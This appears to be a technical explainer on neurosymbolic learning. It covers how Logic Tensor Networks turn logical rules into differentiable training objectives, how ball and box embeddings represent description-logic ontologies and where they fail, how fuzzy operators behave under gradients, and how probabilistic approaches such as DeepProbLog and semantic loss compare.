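The Iris flowers can be classified with a single predicate, P(x, l), or with three predicates, A(x), B(x) and C(x), one for each species. Badreddine and colleagues found the single predicate more effective, though they give no figures for the comparison. Its network has 515 parameters because the three species share all the hidden layers and differ only in the output layer, while three separate networks of the same shape would have 1,491 in total. The single predicate also lets a formula quantify over labels, as in ∀x ∃l P(x, l), "every flower has some label".

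The same syntax allows different architectures, however. Badreddine and colleagues also describe one-place predicates *cat*, *dog* and *horse* that each use a different output of the same network, so separate symbols can share weights. An advantage of separate networks is that adding a fourth class leaves the other three unchanged, whereas adding a softmax output lowers all the existing outputs because their total is fixed.

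### Axioms that nobody wrote down

The Iris and crab classifiers have hidden layers of the same sizes, but only the crab classifier needed rules against membership in two mutually exclusive classes, because it applies a separate *sigmoid* (logistic function) to each output instead of a softmax.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the truth degrees of "x is an A" and "x is a B". Under softmax, all the outputs add up to 1, so $a + b \le 1$. The product of two non-negative numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so

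$$ab \le \left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{4}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1 - ab \ge 0.75.$$

If "and" is multiplication and "not" is subtraction from 1, a softmax over classes that include A and B gives the formula "x is not both an A and a B" a truth degree of at least 0.75 for all inputs and parameter values. With independent sigmoids, both outputs can be close to 1, so the truth degree can be arbitrarily close to 0.

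The size of the guarantee depends on the operation chosen for "and". Two common alternatives to the product are the minimum of $a$ and $b$, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction, max(a + b − 1, 0). For a predicate with three labels, the possible truth degrees are:

| Formula | Softmax | Independent sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| Not both A and B, with product | at least 0.75 | anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Not both A and B, with minimum | at least 0.5 | anywhere between 0 and 1 |
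| Not both A and B, with Łukasiewicz | always 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| A or B or C, with the "or" that matches product | at least 0.70 | anywhere between 0 and 1 |

Untrained sigmoids return roughly 0.5, and two outputs of 0.5 give the first formula a score of 0.75, so that score is no evidence that a network has learned anything.

A softmax over three species also makes the less obvious assumption, shown in the last row, that every input belongs to one of them. It will therefore treat a tulip's measurements as some mixture of irises. The crab network can return values near 0 for both colours, and Badreddine and colleagues note that their two exclusion rules allow for crabs of some other colour. Using one softmax for the two colours and another for the two sexes would build in both exclusions, but it would no longer allow for another colour.

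The parametric form can also fix an axiom's truth value at a low level. Badreddine and colleagues group points into four clusters with a softmax predicate C(x, c), and one of their axioms is ∀x ∃c C(x, c), "every point belongs to some cluster". For the first 100 passes through the data, they compute ∃ as a plain average over the clusters. The four softmax outputs for each point always add up to 1, so their average is always 0.25. The axiom therefore has a truth degree of 0.25 whatever the network outputs, and it cannot guide training until they switch to an average that gives high values more weight.

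A predicate need not have parameters of its own. Badreddine and colleagues mention defining a classifier by a formula over other predicates, so that all its weights come from them. If *Cat* is defined as the product of *Animal* and *Feline*, its truth value for an object cannot exceed that of *Animal*, however the weights are trained.

Knowledge built into the parametric form holds whatever the training data, but it is easy to lose. The Iris formulas include no exclusivity rules, so copying them into a system with sigmoids weakens the theory even though the axioms stay the same. Different formulas may then follow from it, as a later section explains.

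### Predicates as balls

With a network predicate, the rule "every cat is an animal" gets its truth degree from a finite list of examples. With a geometric form, the rule can be checked for all inputs at once. Each class is a region of space, and an object belongs to the class if its vector lies in the region. "Every C is a D", written C ⊑ D and called *subsumption*, means the region for C lies inside the region for D. Researchers developed these methods mainly for *ontologies*, large formal vocabularies such as the Gene Ontology in biology, and write the rules in *description logics*, restricted languages designed for writing such rules.

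Kulmanov, Liu-Wei and colleagues (2019), in *EL Embeddings*, represent each class as a ball. Their *loss*, the penalty that training minimises, for C ⊑ D is

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert c - d\rVert + r_C - r_D - \gamma\right),$$

where $c$ and $d$ are the centres, $r_C$ and $r_D$ the radii, and $\gamma$ a margin that the designer sets. A further term pulls every centre to a distance of 1 from the origin.

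Suppose *Cat* has centre (1, 0) and radius 0.3, and *Animal* has centre (0.8, 0.6) and radius 1. The centres are √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63 apart, so the farthest point of *Cat* is 0.63 + 0.3 = 0.93 from the centre of *Animal*. This is less than 1, so *Cat* lies entirely inside *Animal*, and with γ = 0 the loss is 0. If *Animal* shrinks to radius 0.8, part of *Cat* lies outside it and the loss is 0.13. A margin of γ = 0.2 would reduce that loss to 0 even though part of *Cat* is still outside, so the guarantees below need a margin of 0 or less.

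The same inequality also applies to truth degrees. If the balls have soft edges, $x$ is a C to degree $\sigma((r_C - \lVert x - c\rVert)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is positive and the same for every class. If the ball for C lies inside the ball for D, the triangle inequality implies that every point is a D to at least the degree that it is a C. Real Logic's usual formula for "if … then", $1 - a + ab$, then gives "if x is a C, then x is a D" a truth degree of at least 0.75 at every point.

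Relations are harder to represent. Kulmanov and colleagues represent a relation as a single vector $r$ that shifts an object to its partner. "Every C has the relation to some D" means that the ball for C, shifted by $r$, lies inside the ball for D. Shifting does not change a ball's size, so the ball for D must be at least as large as the ball for C. This is awkward for a rule like "every person was born in some country", because there are far fewer countries than people.

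A shift also gives each object exactly one partner. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when an object needs two partners of incompatible kinds. If Ann has a son and a daughter, and nobody is both a boy and a girl, then Ann's ball, shifted by the vector for "has child", must lie inside two regions that do not overlap. Only an empty ball can do that, and an empty ball lies inside every region, so Ann herself counts as both a boy and a girl.

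### When zero loss guarantees a model

A *model* of a set of axioms is an interpretation in which all of them are true. Kulmanov and colleagues state as a theorem that the axioms have a model if γ is at most 0 and the total loss is 0, but the theorem is false as stated.

Bourgaux and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to two axioms, "nothing is a unicorn" and "Bob is a unicorn". The method treats Bob as a class with one member, so it represents both Bob and *Unicorn* as balls. If the two balls have the same centre and radius 0, both are empty, because the balls exclude their boundaries. This satisfies the first axiom, which requires *Unicorn* to be empty, and the second, which requires Bob's ball to lie inside *Unicorn*. With γ = 0 the loss is 0, even though the two axioms have no model.

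A strictly negative margin γ prevents this example, because *Unicorn* then needs a positive radius to contain Bob. But it also rules out zero loss for two classes with the same members. Zero loss for both A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A requires $\lVert a - b\rVert + r_A - r_B$ and $\lVert a - b\rVert + r_B - r_A$ to be at most γ. Adding these inequalities gives $\lVert a - b\rVert \le \gamma$, which cannot hold for a negative γ because distances are nonnegative.

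Even a negative margin is not sufficient with the losses as Kulmanov and colleagues print them. For rules of the form "whatever has the relation to some C is a D", the loss is 0 as soon as the two balls overlap enough, although the rule requires one to lie inside the other. For example, these four axioms contradict each other: Ann is a nurse, every nurse works in some hospital, whoever works in a hospital is hospital staff, and no nurse is hospital staff. Yet every loss is 0, even at γ = −0.1, if "works in a hospital" is a ball of radius 1 around (1, 0), *Staff* is a ball of radius 0.6 around (0, 1), and *Nurse* is a ball of radius 0.3 around (1, 0), with a smaller ball for Ann at its centre. *Nurse* then lies inside the "works in a hospital" ball and well clear of *Staff*. The "works in a hospital" and *Staff* balls overlap because their centres are 1.41 apart, which is less than the sum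 of their radii, 1.6.

Box²EL, the method in *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (2023), represents classes as boxes with sides parallel to the axes and individuals as points, which cannot be empty. Each relation has two boxes, a head for the objects that have the relation and a tail for their partners. Each object also has a *bump*, a vector that shifts the objects it is related to. If the margin γ is at most 0 and the loss is 0, the boxes are a model of the axioms. According to the paper, training may not reach a loss of 0 in practice.

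A model of the axioms can still contain relations that don't follow from them. Bourgaux and colleagues point out that zero loss requires every bump to be zero, so a relation holds between everything in its head and everything in its tail. Suppose every violinist plays some violin and every pianist plays some piano. Violinists are then in the head of "plays" and pianos are in its tail, so every violinist also plays some piano. Nonzero bumps can avoid this, but they also allow the boxes to meet all of Box²EL's geometric conditions when the axioms contradict each other.

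### What regions can and cannot represent

Bourgaux and colleagues call a method *sound* if axioms with a geometric model always have an ordinary one, and *complete* if the reverse holds. They assess each method on its own rule language, so the rows of this table are not a ranking:

| Method | Class | Relation | Sound | Complete | Implemented by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL Embeddings | ball | shift | no | no | yes |
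| BoxEL | box | scaling and shift | yes | no | yes |
| Box²EL | box with a bump | two boxes | only at zero loss | no | yes |
| Convex geometric models | any convex region | convex region of pairs | yes | yes | no |
| Axis-aligned cones | cone | any set of pairs | yes | yes | no |

A region is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Balls and boxes are convex, and using them to represent classes can impose rules that nobody stated. For example, four classes might be represented by convex regions in the plane, with the rule that no dish is vegan, gluten-free, cheap and quick all at once. By Helly's theorem (1923), if every three of four convex regions in the plane share a point, then all four do. The rule means that the four regions can't share a point, so some three of them can't either. The geometry therefore adds a rule such as "no dish is vegan, cheap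 and quick", which doesn't follow from the original. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the same problem arises for any such rule about more than $d + 1$ classes, so the number of dimensions affects which extra rules are imposed.

If every relation must be a convex region, a model cannot represent some consistent sets of facts. Suppose Ann and Bob are siblings of each other, each is identical to themselves, and nobody is their own sibling. If each pair of people is represented by concatenating their vectors, "sibling" must contain the midpoint between (Ann, Bob) and (Bob, Ann), and "identical" must contain the midpoint between (Ann, Ann) and (Bob, Bob). These midpoints are the same point, so the two relations overlap even though they should exclude each other. The convex models in the table are complete only because their rule language cannot state that two relations exclude each other.

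Negation is hard to represent with balls and boxes because the space outside them is not convex. The cone method represents the negation of a class by its *polar cone*. For example, the polar cone of the quadrant where both coordinates are positive or zero is the quadrant where both are negative or zero. The point (1, −1) lies in neither quadrant, so the method can leave open whether an object belongs to a class. In Real Logic, by contrast, the truth degrees of a formula and its negation always add up to 1.

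In 2024, none of the implemented methods that Bourgaux and colleagues examined was complete. Newer methods were designed to close this gap. *DELE* (2024) describes TransBox, a box method intended to capture every logical operation of EL++, the description logic that Kulmanov and colleagues use. *BoxLitE* (2026) uses convex optimisation to obtain a *faithful* embedding. In the strong sense, a faithful embedding makes true only what follows from the axioms.

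Strong faithfulness is not always desirable. If a grounding makes true only the facts that follow from the knowledge base, it cannot predict new ones, such as an untested interaction between two proteins. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for general rules, but only consistency with the knowledge base for facts about individuals.

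## Turning rules into a training objective

Once every symbol has a fixed or parametric grounding, each formula in the knowledge base has a truth degree that depends on the parameters θ. Training raises these truth degrees using *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces a loss. This requires numerical versions of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists" whose values respond to small changes in their inputs.

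### Connectives as arithmetic

Logic Tensor Networks usually use the *product* connectives, some of which have already appeared. For formulas A and B with truth degrees $a$ and $b$, they are:

| Formula | Truth degree |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − a |
| A ∧ B | ab |
| A ∨ B | a + b − ab |
| A → B | 1 − a + ab |

The formulas for "or" and "if-then" follow from those for "not" and "and". "A or B" means that A and B are not both false, which gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", which gives (1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b = 1 − a + ab. When the inputs are only 0 and 1, all four formulas agree with the ordinary truth tables.

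When truth degrees can lie between 0 and 1, some classical laws still hold and others fail. Double negation still cancels out, and "if A then B" always has the same truth degree as "if not B then not A". But if A has truth degree a, then "A and A" has truth degree a², which is only 0.25 when a = 0.5. "A or not A", which is always true in classical logic, has truth degree 1 − a + a², which is 0.75 at a = 0.5 and higher on either side. Adding this formula to a knowledge base would therefore affect training, even though it contains no information about the world. It would push every value of a away from 0.5, towards whichever of 0 and 1 is closer.

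### Quantifiers as generalised means

A quantifier has to turn a list of truth degrees $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into one. Badreddine and colleagues use two generalised means:

$$\exists:\ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \forall:\ 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The designer chooses the exponent $p \ge 1$. The mean for "for all" averages the errors $1 - a_i$, the distances from full truth, and a higher $p$ gives large errors more weight. Suppose a predicate returns 0.9 for three objects and 0.1 for a fourth:

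| Exponent | "For all" | "There exists" |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p = 2 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| p = 6 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| limit as p grows | 0.10 (the minimum) | 0.90 (the maximum) |

At p = 1 both quantifiers are the plain average, so "every object is a cat" and "some object is a cat" have the same truth degree. The higher the exponent for "for all", the more a single exception lowers the statement's truth degree.

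The mean for "there exists" also differs from classical logic in that it reaches 1 only if every instance is fully true, whereas classically one true instance is enough. In digit addition, four pairs of digits add up to 3. A perfect classifier gives the correct pair the value 1 and the other three the value 0, so the statement "some pair of digits with sum 3 matches the images" has a truth degree of 0.25 at p = 1, 0.5 at p = 2 and 0.79 at p = 6. For a sum of 18, which only 9 + 9 produces, the truth degree with a perfect classifier is 1 at every p.

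### Satisfaction and the search over θ

The final step combines the truth degrees of all the formulas in the knowledge base $K$ into one number, the satisfaction. The operator that does this is called SatAgg, and it is usually the "for all" mean with p = 2. Learning is then the search for

$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \operatorname{SatAgg}_{\phi \in K}\ G(\phi \mid \theta),$$

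where argmax stands for the value of θ that makes the expression after it as large as possible. In practice, the software minimises the loss 1 − SatAgg on one batch of data at a time. Designers can also subtract a penalty for large parameter values, as in other machine learning.

The dog classifier of Carraro and colleagues has two formulas: *Dog* is true of every dog image, and ¬*Dog* is true of every cat image. Suppose a batch has three dogs, for which the network returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three cats, for which it returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With p = 2, the first formula has a truth degree of 0.63 and the second 0.78. SatAgg combines them into 0.70, so the loss is 0.30. The software then calculates how each weight in the network affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. At p = 2, the dog at 0.4 has six times as much influence on the update as the dog at 0.9, because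 its error is 0.6 rather than 0.1.

Ordinary supervised learning is thus a special case in which every formula states a label. Satisfaction still differs from accuracy. If a classifier returns 0.7 for every positive example and 0.3 for every negative one, its accuracy is 100% at a threshold of 0.5, but its satisfaction is only 0.7. On the Iris dataset, accuracy came close to 100% after about 100 epochs, while satisfaction kept rising for the remaining 400 and ended a little above 0.8.

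What the search changes depends on the kind of symbol:

- Learning a constant means finding its vector, which amounts to learning an embedding. The gradient passes through the predicates and moves the point itself.
- Learning a function means fitting a mapping to target values, which is regression, or training a network that generates new objects. In the house-price task, Badreddine and colleagues trained on 330 of the 414 houses, and the predictions correlated strongly with the recorded prices.
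- Learning a predicate means learning a classifier, with or without labels. In the clustering task, the formulas say only that every point has a cluster, no cluster is empty, close points belong together and distant points do not. Training on 200 artificial points reached a satisfaction of 0.857 and recovered the four groups, though nothing in the formulas determines which group gets which name.

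The objective has no separate weights for formulas. Badreddine and colleagues suggest weighting a formula φ indirectly by replacing it with $w \wedge \varphi$, where $w$ is an extra atom whose truth degree acts as the weight, and say this weight could be learned. However, if "and" is computed as a product, the derivative of the conjunction's truth degree with respect to $w$ is the truth degree of φ, which is never negative. Maximising satisfaction alone would only push $w$ towards 1, so learning a useful weight would need an additional term in the objective.

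### The gradient of a single rule

Rules of the form "if A then B" make up much of the background knowledge people write down, and their gradient has a surprising consequence. Take the rule "if the image shows a pedestrian, the car must stop". Suppose that for some image the network for the premise returns $a = 0.6$ and the network for the conclusion returns $b = 0.2$. The truth degree is

$$1 - a + ab = 1 - 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.52,$$

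and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = -(1-b) = -0.8, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b} = a = 0.6.$$

Both changes raise the truth degree, but lowering the premise's value raises it by a third more than raising the conclusion's value by the same amount. If each value moves by 0.1 times its derivative, $a$ falls to 0.52, $b$ rises to 0.26, and the rule's truth degree rises to 0.62.

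If the steps are small and act directly on the two truth degrees, $a^2 - (1-b)^2$ stays constant. Here it is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so $a$ reaches 0 when $(1-b)^2 = 0.28$, at $b \approx 0.47$. The rule is then fully true because its premise, that there is a pedestrian, has truth degree 0. More generally, the premise's truth degree goes to 0 if $a + b$ starts below 1, and the conclusion's goes to 1 if $a + b$ starts above 1.

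In a real network, the truth degrees usually come from a sigmoid, so each derivative is multiplied by the sigmoid's slope. If the two predicates have separate sigmoids, the derivatives with respect to the sigmoid inputs are −0.19 for the premise and +0.10 for the conclusion, so the rule's effect on the premise's input is about twice as strong. Labels, other rules and shared weights also affect how the truth degrees change during training.

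Satisfying a rule by making its premise false is called *vacuous* satisfaction. In the extreme case, a pedestrian predicate that returns 0 for every image makes the rule fully true for all of them. Something else in the knowledge base, such as a few labelled pedestrians, has to rule this out.

Lowering the premise's value is sometimes correct, though. If the car really may drive on, we can conclude that there is no pedestrian. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*, and the inference from a true premise to a true conclusion *modus ponens*. But the gradient depends only on the current values of $a$ and $b$, regardless of which one is wrong.

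This problem is a central theme of *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020), which uses the example "all ravens are black". When a classifier labels an object as a raven that isn't black, the object is most likely not a raven, since the world contains far more non-black things than ravens. The rule also has the same truth degree on a batch of a thousand black ravens and one white raven as on a batch of a thousand white shoes and one white raven, so its truth degree doesn't show how often its premise was true.

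They measured these effects on handwritten digits, using labels for 1% of the images and rules for the rest. The rules concerned a predicate *same*; one example is "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they show the same digit". With the product operators, only 8% of the total gradient went into raising conclusions and 92% into lowering premises. Of the gradient on premises, 99% was in the right direction, but random guessing could do about as well because nearly all premises are false. Of the gradient on conclusions, 72% was in the right direction, compared with about 10% for guessing.

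Training that lowers the truth of a rule's premise can make a predicate false of everything, but it is also a large part of why learning from rules works. The Gödel implication never lowers the premise, because its derivative with respect to the premise is always 0. In these experiments it reached 90.5% accuracy on digits, worse than the 95.2% of a network trained on the labels alone. The Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − a + b, 1) for premise a and conclusion b, has the same derivative with respect to the conclusion but also lowers the premise, and it reached 96.0%.

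The product implication also has a large derivative with respect to the premise even where the rule already holds. At a = 0.05 and b = 0.05, the truth degree is 0.95 but the derivative is −0.95, larger in magnitude than the −0.8 in the pedestrian example. In most batches, such cases far outnumber the violations. The "for all" mean with p = 2 helps because it multiplies each derivative by the instance's error. The pedestrian example, with an error of 0.48, then has about 8.5 times the influence of the satisfied case. Van Krieken and colleagues also designed *sigmoidal* implications, which pass the truth degree through an S-shaped curve that flattens the gradient where the rule is nearly true.

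### Guarded quantifiers

If a rule's premise is already known for every object, a *guarded quantifier* can leave out the vacuous instances by ranging only over the objects that meet a condition. "For every x such that m(x), φ(x)" replaces "for every x, if m(x) then φ(x)". The two are equivalent in classical logic but not in Real Logic.

Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, where the condition m has the values 0, 1 and 1, and φ has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With the implication, the rule is fully true for the first object because the premise is false, so the plain average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.833. With the guard, the first object is left out and the average is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The difference grows with the number of objects that fail the condition. Adding 97 more would raise the implication's value to 0.995 and leave the guarded value at 0.75.

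The excluded objects have no gradient either, so training cannot satisfy the rule by changing them. But the guard is a yes-or-no test with no gradient, so training on the rule cannot improve the condition. Guards therefore suit known conditions, such as whether two digits add up to the label. A designer can put a learned predicate in a guard by applying the rule only to objects that score above a threshold. This brings back a form of vacuous truth, because Real Logic gives "for all" the value 1 and "there exists" the value 0 when no object passes the test.

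### Which operators train well

Van Krieken and colleagues tested many alternatives to the product operators and identified two main faults an operator can have. An operator has a *vanishing* gradient if its derivative is 0 over a whole range of inputs, so that training gets no signal there. An operator is *single-passing* if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative at a time.

The Łukasiewicz conjunction, max(a + b − 1, 0), is zero and has zero gradient whenever a + b is below 1, which is half of all inputs. When it is extended to a "for all" over $n$ objects, only 1/n! of inputs have a usable gradient, or about one in 3.6 million for ten objects. The minimum is single-passing, meaning that only its smallest input receives a gradient. If it stands for "for all" in the raven rule and one raven is covered in red paint, the entire correction goes to that raven.

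Their main comparison used *symmetric* configurations, in which "or", "if", "for all" and "there exists" all derive from one version of "and". A second set of rules concerned pairs of digits that add up to 9. These are the accuracies on single digits, with "if A then B" defined as "not A, or B":

| Operators | "Same digit" rules | "Sum is 9" rules |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 95.2% | 95.2% |
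| Minimum and maximum | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% |

Only the product family clearly beat the labels-only network on both sets of rules, though one setting of the adjustable Yager family showed a smaller gain. The comparison is not quite even, because the rules had ten times as much weight in the product runs as in the others.

Mixed configurations, which take operators from different families, did better still, and the best reached 98.0% using both sets of rules. But in one mixed configuration, with the other operators held fixed, the product versions of "and" and "or" reached only 20.3% on the "sum is 9" rules, while the Łukasiewicz versions reached 97.0%, even though they work poorly as quantifiers. Flat regions do less harm when an operator has only a few inputs. The finding that the product trains best therefore applies to whole configurations,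 not to each operator separately.

Mixing operators also has a logical drawback. In a symmetric configuration, many classically equivalent formulas have equal truth degrees, so the phrasing of a rule matters less. The best mixed configurations lose this property. Rules were also not the best way to learn digits from few labels. Van Krieken and colleagues note that Ladder Networks, a method that uses no logic, had already reached 98.9% accuracy with 100 labelled images.

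For "for all", they recommend the product of all the truth degrees. They compute it as a sum of logarithms because multiplying many small numbers soon gives values too small for a computer to represent. The mean with p = 2 did almost as well in their tests (96.2% against 96.3%), and it keeps the result between 0 and 1. Badreddine and colleagues chose the means and combined them with the product connectives.

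They also had to fix the gradients in some edge cases. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so if both values are 0, both gradients are 0. The derivatives of the generalised means can instead become very large, because they can involve division by a number close to 0. The *stable* product operators first move the inputs slightly away from the end of the scale where the problem occurs, for example by replacing $a$ with $(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon$ for a tiny $\epsilon$. As a result, the conjunction of A and a fully true statement is no longer exactly as true as A.

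### Working with logarithms throughout

Using logarithms only for "for all" limits which formulas one can write. The sum of logarithms is negative or 0, so it can't be an input to an "or" that takes truth degrees, as in "everyone in the first group smokes, or everyone in the second group does". *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) therefore computes the whole formula in logarithms.

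"And" becomes addition. "Or" and "there exists" become a smooth version of the maximum, because the exact maximum passes a gradient to only one of its inputs. The usual smooth maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, can exceed the true maximum and give truth degrees above 1. Replacing the sum with an average keeps the result at or below the true maximum.

The sum for "for all" gives universal rules too much weight as the batch grows. Over a batch of $m$ objects, its gradients with respect to the logarithms of the truth degrees add up to $m$, while those for "there exists" add up to 1. In a batch of 800, a universal rule would therefore have 800 times the influence of an existential one. Averaging the logarithms gives both a total of 1. The truth degree of "for all" is then the geometric mean of the instances' truth degrees rather than their product.

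Negation is difficult to handle in logarithms, so the method first rewrites every formula until "not" applies only to atoms. With these operators, the rewritten formula can be less true than the original, but never more true. If training raises the rewritten formula to some truth degree, the original is therefore at least that true.

The tests were two-digit addition and clustering 801 gene-expression samples into five groups that roughly match five types of cancer. The new configuration outperformed earlier ones, and each change was necessary for the result. It still does not prevent vacuous satisfaction. In the pedestrian example, "not A, or B" compares 1 − a = 0.4 with b = 0.2. With an exact maximum, the whole correction would go to the premise, and with a sufficiently sharp smooth maximum, most of it does.

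The generalised means are still used alongside this alternative. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies them to business processes, with individual loan applications as constants and "approved" as a neural predicate. *sLTN* cites other recent applications, such as medical image segmentation, detecting the stance of a text and checking offers in regulated procurement.

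### Digit addition

Digit addition shows how much the exponent matters in practice. The network for *digit* learns only from sums, through a "there exists" over the pairs of digits that fit each sum. Badreddine and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that takes both images and chooses among the 19 possible sums:

| Training pairs | Logic Tensor Network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
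| 30,000 | 98.04% | 95.95% |
| 3,000 | 93.49% | 70.59% |

These results date from 2020 and are now of interest mainly for how the training worked. As in the two-digit version, the advantage is largest when data are scarce, because the rule supplies the arithmetic that the ordinary network has to learn from examples. DeepProbLog, which treats the network's outputs as probabilities, had reported similar figures of 97.20% and 92.18%. Adding the logic increased the running time for a test batch of 32 pairs from 1.45 to 3.44 milliseconds.

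The percentages measure correct sums, not correct digits. If the network reads a 3 and an 8 as a 4 and a 7, the sum is still 11 and counts as correct. If errors were independent and never cancelled out, a sum accuracy of 98.04% would correspond to a digit accuracy of about 99.0%, and 93.49% to about 96.7%. The scores provide no evidence for either assumption.

For "there exists", the exponent p started at 1 and rose gradually to 6. The derivative of the mean with respect to each candidate is proportional to the candidate's truth degree raised to the power p − 1. If two candidate pairs in an untrained network have truth degrees of 0.012 and 0.008, they have equal influence at p = 1, but at p = 6 the first has 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as much as the second. Early in training, that difference in truth degree comes from the random starting weights, and a high exponent would reinforce it. In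 the two-digit task, keeping p constant at 2 gave poor results.

Keeping p = 1 throughout trained well. With a softmax classifier, the truth degree is then the probability that the two digits have the right sum, divided by the number of candidate pairs. This is sensible to maximise but is a poor truth degree for "there exists", as the value of 0.25 for a perfect classifier shows. The schedule for p is a compromise between training well and having a truth degree that can be interpreted afterwards.

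As in the two-digit task, these figures are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs. Even with the schedule, about one run in five got stuck in a *local optimum*, a setting that no small change improves although much better ones exist. At that rate, about three of the 15 runs would get stuck, so the selection probably removed all of those and a couple of the weaker successes too. The published figures therefore describe successful runs, and someone training the system once should expect worse results on average.

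### Smokers, friends and cancer

In digit addition, the constants are fixed and the data agree with the rule. In the smoking and friendship example, training has to find the vectors of the 14 people and the three predicates together, from facts that contradict the rules.

The people, called a to n, form a group of eight and a group of six. The knowledge base records who smokes (a, e, f, g, j and n) and 12 friendships, each between members of the same group. It records who has cancer only for the first group, where a and e have it. The rules are that nobody is their own friend, friendship is mutual, everyone has a friend, friends of smokers smoke, and smokers have cancer. The last rule also appears as its contrapositive, "whoever does not have cancer does not smoke". Under the product connectives the two forms always have the same truth degree, so listing both counts the rule twice.

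The facts break these rules in several places. Two people, f and g, smoke and do not have cancer, and five of the 12 friendships join a smoker to a non-smoker. In classical logic, no interpretation satisfies this knowledge base, and every statement follows from it. Real Logic only requires a compromise that satisfies the knowledge base to a high degree.

The exponents determine which rules may have exceptions. Badreddine and colleagues used p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, and p = 2 for the other universal rules. If "smokers have cancer" is fully false for f and g and fully true for the other 12 people, its truth degree is 0.62 at p = 2 and 0.28 at p = 6. For "there exists", which occurs in "everyone has a friend", they used p = 1 for the first 200 passes and p = 6 for the remaining 800.

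After training, the friendships came out as expected. The system also applied the cancer rule to the second group, inferring cancer for smokers without any health data for that group. The vectors seemed to be arranged so that one straight boundary could separate smokers from non-smokers, and another could separate people with cancer from those without.

For f and g, training slightly altered the given facts about smoking and cancer. Real Logic treats each fact as another formula in the objective, so training will lower a fact's truth value if doing so raises the truth of the rules by more. This is useful when the facts contain errors. Here, though, the rule is more doubtful than the facts, since many smokers do not have cancer.

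The rule that friends of smokers smoke was only partly satisfied after training, because satisfying it fully would have lowered the overall satisfaction. A high truth degree for this rule would be easy to misread. Suppose the predicates reproduced the stated facts exactly, with friendship mutual and no friendships beyond those listed. The rule would then fail for only five of the 14 × 14 = 196 ordered pairs of people, giving it a truth degree of 0.84 at p = 2. But it would hold vacuously for 183 of those pairs, because the first person doesn't smoke or the two aren't friends. All five failures are among the other 13 pairs, so a guard that kept only those pairs would lower the truth degree to 0.38.

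## Treating a predicate's output as a probability

In Logic Tensor Networks, an output of 0.7 from *Pedestrian* means that "this image shows a pedestrian" is true to degree 0.7. The main alternative is to treat the statement as either true or false, and 0.7 as the probability that it is true. The network can be the same in both cases, but the system combines its outputs differently, so the network learns different things from the rules.

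### Summing over the possible concepts

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) added neural networks to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, an image is a symbol like any other constant, and the logic never operates on its pixels. To evaluate an atom such as digit(img₁, 3), the program passes the image to a network and uses the output as the atom's probability.

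Take the earlier rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the network returns 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, which is a modelling choice, there are four possibilities:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.72 | stop |
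| no | yes | 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.08 | go |

The probability of "stop" is the sum of the first three rows, 0.92. In general, the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\,\models\, K} p(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over all assignments of values to the concepts, and $(c, y) \models K$ means that the assignment and the label together satisfy the rules $K$. (If the rules allow several labels for one assignment, or none, the sums for the different labels must also be rescaled to add up to 1.)

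Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the correct labels. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game that the player wins if at least one of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The system receives only images of the coins and whether the player won. Suppose the network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and the current estimate for a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Its derivative is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with respect to the second's. Ordinary backpropagation passes these derivatives into the network, and the same training step updates the estimate for the urn.

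### The same sum as a penalty

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the *semantic loss* as the negative logarithm of this sum. For the image above with the label "stop", it is −log 0.92 ≈ 0.08. If the network had returned 0.1 and 0.2, the sum would be 0.28 and the loss 1.27. Designers multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the network's usual loss. After training, the network predicts the labels without the rules. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that the method is limited to propositional logic, which has no variables, whereas DeepProbLog works with first-order rules.

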